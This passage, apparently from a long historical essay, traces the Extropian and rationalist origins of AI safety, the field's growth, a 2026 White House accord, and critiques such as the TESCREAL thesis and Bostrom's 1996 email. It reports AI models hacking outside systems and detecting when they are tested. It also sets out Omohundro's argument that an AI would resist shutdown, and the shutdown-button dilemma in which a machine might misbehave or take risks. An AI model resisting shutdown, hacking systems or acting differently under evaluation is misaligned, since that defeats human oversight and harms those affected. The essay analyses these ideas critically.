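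Ough found fault on both sides. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated his 1996 message about race, then cleared him. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the message played no part in the decision.

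When it closed, the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that leading AI companies and government agencies now pursued topics that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". Because others had taken up the work, Oxford did less damage by closing the institute than it would have in 2010, when the institute did a large part of the world's research on the subject.

### How many people work on AI safety

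*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the best recent count of people working full time on AI safety. It estimates about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work, based on staff estimates for every organisation the author could find. The author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

| Year | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Extropy Institute members and other list readers | About 860 |
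| 1997 | A year's dues from 360 members | About $11,000 |
| 2006 | Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, besides Bostrom | 3 |
| 2006–2012 | Martin School's funding of the institute, in total | £1.3 million |
| 2015 | Technical safety researchers worldwide | 30–50 |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the institute | £13.3 million |
| 2022 | People working full time on AI safety | About 400 |
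| 2025 | People working full time on AI safety | About 1,100 |

These numbers are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". The author also assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff, which exaggerates the figures for early years. The estimate for 2015 is about 50 technical researchers, but a reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30. The recent figures are more likely to be too low. Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising as overlooked people are found, and calculated that the true number today might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200 technical researchers.

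Almost none of the people counted work at the early group's institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, and Yudkowsky's institute has five people in the count, all in advocacy. Governments employ many more. The count includes 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent, who together make up about an eighth of the field.

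The number of people trying to join has grown even faster. Training fellowships expected between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, though there were too few senior researchers to supervise them all. Funding remains concentrated. By one estimate from the spring of 2026, well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Research that makes AI more capable is also growing faster than research that makes it safe. One reader of the 2025 count estimated that capabilities research was growing 30–40% a year, compared with the count's 21% for technical safety.

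### Political attention

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought perhaps the project should reach the Singularity without the subject ever becoming a public issue. It became one in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That November, China, the United States and 26 other countries endorsed a declaration on AI risks at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

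On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In a single page, they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. A series of safety failures, including the hacking of outside systems by OpenAI's models, prompted the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes clear that the accord is voluntary, so companies that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

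The White House had adopted the word "superintelligence" but not Bostrom's concept of it, despite what the title suggests. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the official term now covers systems that fall far short of the best human minds. The early group's ideas were easier to recognise in Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion.

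Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the kind of machine that Good thought in 1965 was necessary for human survival. The bill has not become law.

The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for binding rules. But Basu describes it as deliberately light-touch, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

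### How much of the growth the early group caused

Much of the evidence suggests that AI's own progress was the main cause of this growth. A decade of discussion on the mailing lists produced only one tiny institute. Governments started to act within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the accord followed break-ins by AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whose students' neural network won the image-recognition contest of 2012, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He said he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, but recent systems had changed his mind.

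Other people would probably have raised the alarm anyway. Wiener had done so before most of the Extropians were born. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner discussed the risks of general AI at some length in his book *Catastrophe*, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Members of Yudkowsky's institute later described his analysis as independent of theirs.

If there were between 30 and 50 technical researchers in 2015 and 300 in 2022, their number grew by roughly 30–40% a year before ChatGPT. It then doubled by 2025, growing about 26% a year, so the growth rate did not rise when the public discovered AI. The other half of the field, which includes policy and advocacy, grew fivefold in those three years, or about 70% a year, although some of that increase comes from a more thorough search. This suggests that technical research was already growing on its own before 2022, and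 that ChatGPT mainly expanded the political side of the field.

The early group deserves much of the credit for that momentum. In 2015 no AI could hold a sensible conversation, but there were already institutes, a bestselling book and donors. Burden et al. attribute the growth after 2014 to both *Superintelligence* and advances in neural networks, but say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the increase in research and funding. Ough thinks AI governance would still have emerged without the Future of Humanity Institute, but later and with fewer people who knew the subject. Sandberg makes similar claims for the institute, though he warns that his account is not unbiased and grants that outside associates often did most of the work to build the field.

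The two causes are also hard to separate, because members of the group helped speed up the progress that later alarmed other people. Thiel invested in DeepMind when it had few other offers, and Altman read Bostrom before he started OpenAI. But others invented the technology. Hinton's students built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, and researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017. Without the Extropians, other companies would probably have built similar systems somewhat later, and far fewer people would have been ready to study the risks when they did. Ough raises the possibility that Altman might have been less alert to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether the institute had done good or harm.

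## Disputes over what the group's origins say about its warnings

Critics called the Extropians a cult in the mid-1990s, but few people cared about the movement's past until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he left two months before he would have received his shares. Two days after the post, Forlini (2026) reported that it had more than 150 million views.

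Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet. More than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done, while Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op.

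Writers then began to ask who these people were. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reported that in 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". A year later Coxon had apparently won a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel admitted that the exact sum was "online gossip". He concluded that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the companies to change them from within, rather than a programmer whom the work had frightened. But he accepted that Coxon was technically skilled and seemed sincere. Coxon's early beliefs may have influenced how he interpreted what he saw at the companies, but they don't show that he had no cause for alarm. Goertzel also has an interest in discrediting the warnings, since he is trying to build AGI before those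 companies do.

Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) went back much further. It traced the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, through a Harry Potter story that drew in recruits, workshops that former participants describe as coercive, and a splinter sect with links to six deaths. Duncan argued that this past matters because the movement's alumni now want the public to trust them. Two days later, Huxiu published a translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), which changed Coxon's deadline from the end of the decade to the end of the century.

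*We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, from the American political site Talking Points Memo, called the popular versions of the movement's ideas absurd and said that their prominence among people who fear AI gave the writer pause. But the writer added that nobody could conclude from this that "AI is fine".

Whether the critics have the history right is a separate question from whether the history has any bearing on the danger. The answer to the second question depends on the kind of claim someone is making. Anyone can examine the steps in Good's argument about machines that design better machines, and Good's character adds nothing to them. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, based partly on systems that outsiders can't inspect, so his background and interests help a reader decide how much weight to give it. Some insiders' claims fall in between. Coxon told Axios'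 *Scoop* (2026) that models now know when people are testing them, a claim that any research group with access to a model can investigate.

Duncan's essay ends with the problem of who oversees the people who evaluate AI systems. According to Huxiu's summary, these evaluators and the people who build the systems belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. The summary lists compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision as remedies. These would be sensible even if the movement's past raised no concerns.

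### Religion in technical dress

The headline of McClellan's 1995 article in *The Observer* described the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". In August 1996 Max More wrote in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #27* that "the frustrating 'cult' accusation" had come up again, this time in an online discussion. Martin Rees later compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, in which some Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Burden et al. call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because at that time the ideas had no formal framework or observations to support them.

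In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found a common pattern. In both, the writers feel alienated from a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to living there in new bodies. In Moravec's books, uploading provides the new body. Geraci was explaining how these authors wrote and why their books appealed to people, not testing their forecasts.

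There is plenty of other evidence of religious feeling. In *Re: >H Dilettantism*, another message of August 1996, Bostrom wrote, "In truth, I tell you: the transhumanist movement is a boiling kettle", and said he could see "a mighty spirit" forming in the steam. He may have been half joking. Duncan describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which almost 500 people, some of them employees of AI organisations, listened to a choir and readings while the chandeliers went out one by one. Raymond Arnold, who invented the ceremony and calls himself a sort of "village priest", told them he didn't think "we're gonna make it".

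Arnold held the first ceremony for nineteen friends in 2011, half a century after Wiener wrote about a bottle factory and Good about an ultraintelligent machine, so the ritual grew out of the warnings. Geraci's pattern also fits the enthusiasts better than the warners, because the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts would kill him along with everyone else, with no equivalent of the Rapture to save the believers.

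Two commenters argued about this in 2007 on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism. One, who wrote as "Utilitarian", granted that some of the motives resembled religious ones. But he argued that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives, and that only examining the substance shows which of them works. His opponent replied that nobody inside the movement could examine the substance impartially. As evidence, he recalled that a programmer had announced on SL4 in 2004 that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI, and that nobody there had seemed to find him ridiculous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero. He also pointed out that a cult needs a leader whom nobody may challenge, and that Kurzweil, Goertzel, Bostrom and Yudkowsky constantly criticised each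 other.

The complaint about impartiality had some merit in 2007, when very few people outside the movement had studied its arguments. It has less now that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have reached similar conclusions independently of the Extropians.

Bostrom's claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives requires no faith, and neither does a related argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He pointed out that a machine with almost any goal will do better at it if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, improves itself and acquires resources. The machine therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off, even if its task is harmless and it has no fear of death. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence.

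Burden et al. describe an attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues to get round the problem with a shutdown button. The designers must decide how much the machine should value letting people press it. If they set the value too low, the machine will resist, and if they set it too high, the machine will behave badly on purpose so that people press the button. If they try to make the machine indifferent to whether the button is pressed, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown unless things go very well.

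The weak point of this reasoning is the assumption that a superintelligence would act to maximise the expected value of some goal. Burden et al. note that humans do not obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence can't require it. That objection could defeat the argument or limit it. Comparing the argument to the Rapture can't help to decide whether it does, but experiments on AI systems can.

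### The TESCREAL thesis

A newer charge is that the warnings reflect the politics and prejudices of the people who first made them. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, introduced the word "TESCREAL" to make this charge. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, for which Goertzel wrote a manifesto, is close to the Extropians' outlook. Longtermism is the view that the effects of people's actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

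Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists survive in the movement, and that companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, which Jaiswal puts at the start of her summary. They say engineers can't establish that a system is safe if nobody has defined what it is for, so they should build systems for definite tasks instead.

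Transhumanism has real historical links to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, and the theologian Dürr, in *Transhumanism*, finds eugenics in the history of transhumanist thought. But the organised movement dates from the late 1980s, and its members wanted individuals to choose their own improvements, whereas the eugenicists of Huxley's youth wanted the state to decide who had children. Critics can reasonably reply that private choices may also produce a society that despises disabled people. That is an objection to transhumanist aims, and someone who rejects those aims completely can still fear being killed by a machine.

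Intelligence testing links eugenics to superintelligence more directly. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that the movement is obsessed with IQ, a measure that eugenicists helped to develop, and that no single number can capture intelligence. If that is right, talk of a machine with an IQ of 10,000 is meaningless. However, Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance in particular fields rather than by IQ, and Good's argument needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

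Torres still applies the label widely. In September, in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) blamed "TESCREAL folks" for what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise Coxon's resignation, and called the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres reasoned that Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach a posthuman future as an existential catastrophe, and that "alignment" means making sure a superintelligence causes no such catastrophe. Torres concluded that an aligned superintelligence would replace present-day humanity with something else.

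Bostrom's definition gives Torres some basis for the accusation, because it covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Yudkowsky has also written of a "glorious transhumanist future". But Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole, so a superintelligence that cured malaria and otherwise left people as they are could count as aligned. Torres limits the accusation to the field as its founders conceived it, and many of the roughly 1,100 people who now work in it have other aims.

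Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, makes the most useful criticism of the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan still thinks the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that opponents in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect AI to determine the future and humanity's descendants to spread to the stars.

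Globaia, which has turned the paper's findings into a data set, includes a similar caution and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Torres is less careful, and in a September 2026 post defined a TESCREAList as "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview". Defined that way, the word only names how people in Silicon Valley think and can't explain why they think that way.

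The media scholar Kessler is also hostile to the movement but gives a narrower account of its origins. He presents longtermism as an ideology that formed in the first two decades of this century from Bostrom's philosophy, the work of his Oxford institute, effective altruism and Silicon Valley discourse. Historians can check this claim against particular papers, people and grants. It also allows for disagreements among the people involved. Bostrom and David Pearce founded their association partly to get away from libertarian politics, and Goertzel, a cosmist, now attacks effective altruists almost as fiercely as Torres does.

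Critics connect longtermism with the warning more often than any other part of the bundle, because it can make trillions of people who may never exist seem to matter more than those alive now. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts, since someone who thinks AI may cause extinction within thirty years has reason to worry, whatever they think of distant generations.

The warning depends on longtermism only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny, and the people who issue it think the probability is large. About 8 billion people are alive, so Hubinger's 10% implies 800 million expected deaths. If the chance were one in a billion, there would be eight expected deaths, and only concern for future generations could make AI a priority.

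The Extropians' libertarianism affected their remedies more than their fears. Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence while he still opposed regulation, and he now asks governments for a worldwide ban. The charge of elitism is harder to answer. He once hoped to bring about the Singularity without a public debate, and both his plan for a friendly machine and Bostrom's would have given a few designers enormous influence. This history is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, but it is a good reason not to let such people decide alone what to do about it.

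### Bostrom's message of 1996

The strongest evidence for the charge of racism is a message that Bostrom, then 23, sent to the Extropians on 24 August 1996, when members were discussing how bluntly to express themselves. In *Re: Offending People's Minds* he wrote that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. He said he liked that sentence and thought it was true, but explained that he meant a lower average IQ and might be wrong about the facts. He wrote that most people would hear only hatred, and illustrated this with a sentence containing a racial slur. He concluded that such candour might not work well outside the list.

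Several members objected. Sarah Marr told Bostrom that nobody could use "stupid" objectively, and that the damage might extend to "Extropianism as a whole". Fred Moulton thought that offering the sentence as an example of a truth was confusing at best. The next day, in words that Marr quoted back to him, Bostrom suggested that the insult might wear off if people used the word as though it were neutral. On the 26th he wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". He was still defending the sentence on the 30th, and Eric Watt Forste answered the next day that the project was probably not worth it. Except for Moulton's, these replies were more about Bostrom's wording and its effects than about his claim about race. Three people can't represent the whole list, but none of them seems to have thought the claim itself was off limits.

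Torres found the message in 2022 and wrote to the people in the thread to find out whether it was genuine. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, who apparently told Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the offensive passage himself, in *Apology for an Old Email*, to pre-empt a smear campaign he feared. He called it "disgusting", apologised without reservation and said he had also apologised within 24 hours in 1996. The messages above fit that account only if he apologised for the slur but kept defending the rest.

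In the same statement he said that unequal schooling, nutrition and health care could lead to differences in cognitive ability, and called this a moral travesty. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents a wide choice in the genetic screening of embryos.

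Oxford University condemned the message. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that he had not explicitly apologised for what he wrote about IQ. Some effective altruists were also unimpressed. One commenter on *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on their forum, thought he seemed mainly to be limiting the damage and might still hold the view to some degree.

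Torres went further in Truthdig and argued that Bostrom probably still believed what he had written. They cited his 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children and gradually lower the intelligence of the species. Bostrom added in the paper that IQ scores had in fact been rising and that evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. In August 2023, Oxford's investigators concluded that Bostrom's apology was sincere and that they did not consider him a racist. Only the extract of their decision that Bostrom chose to post is public.

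Nobody disputes that he wrote the message, and it is fair evidence about him and about what the list would tolerate. It is unrelated to his argument, two years later, that a very intelligent machine might also be very wicked. It is more relevant to his views on which human traits people should enhance, since anyone who ranks groups of people by intelligence may make bad choices for them.

### Whether the warners started the race

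The third charge is that the people who feared superintelligence helped bring it closer. Their money and ideas did reach DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Torres (2026) added another link in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*. According to a *New York Times* profile cited there, Dario Amodei, then at Princeton, talked excitedly to a friend one night in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and told him that machines might surpass the human brain in their lifetimes.

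Torres takes this as proof that Amodei belongs to the bundle. But the same book drew Torres into transhumanism at about the same time, and Torres, who later worked as a research assistant on its sequel, is now founding an institute to oppose the whole worldview. So reading Kurzweil does not determine what a person will do. Kurzweil was also mainly an enthusiast, so his influence on Amodei is poor evidence that warnings started the race.

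Participants sometimes claim more influence than their critics allege. Max More told Roots of Progress that Extropians were behind Bitcoin and had also developed "AI and neural nets", but researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s.

Critics need more than a list of acquaintances to show that the group started the race or sped it up. The best evidence would be letters and emails in which founders gave their reasons at the time. Records of who else was willing to invest would show whether a company could have managed without the group's money. A comparison with developers who had no ties to the group would show how fast AI was advancing anyway.

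Sam Altman's 2015 email to Musk about building powerful AI before Google is evidence of the first kind for OpenAI. There is some evidence of the second kind for DeepMind, because few investors would listen to its founders. The third kind suggests the group had less influence, since other researchers at Google invented the transformer. But Google did not offer the public a chatbot until OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The group therefore probably had more effect on when companies began to compete openly than on whether anyone would invent the technology. Whether that brought powerful AI forward by months or by years is a guess.

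Coxon's career illustrates how the process can work. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, encouraged talented young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change the companies from inside. Brennan says the charity consistently advised against harmful jobs, but people disagree about whether jobs at AI companies are harmful. Even if Coxon joined the companies to change them, he spent three years making their models more capable. He told Axios that employees sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify continuing. Vinge had expected governments to reason this way about each other.

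If the group helped create the danger it warned about, that is no reason to think superintelligence is safe. But it does count against one of the group's remedies, that careful people should build superintelligence before careless people do, because each careful company has so far given its rivals another reason to hurry.

Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of military force. Yudkowsky, whose movement Torres has spent years attacking, also wants a ban and openly accepts that enforcing it might require such force.
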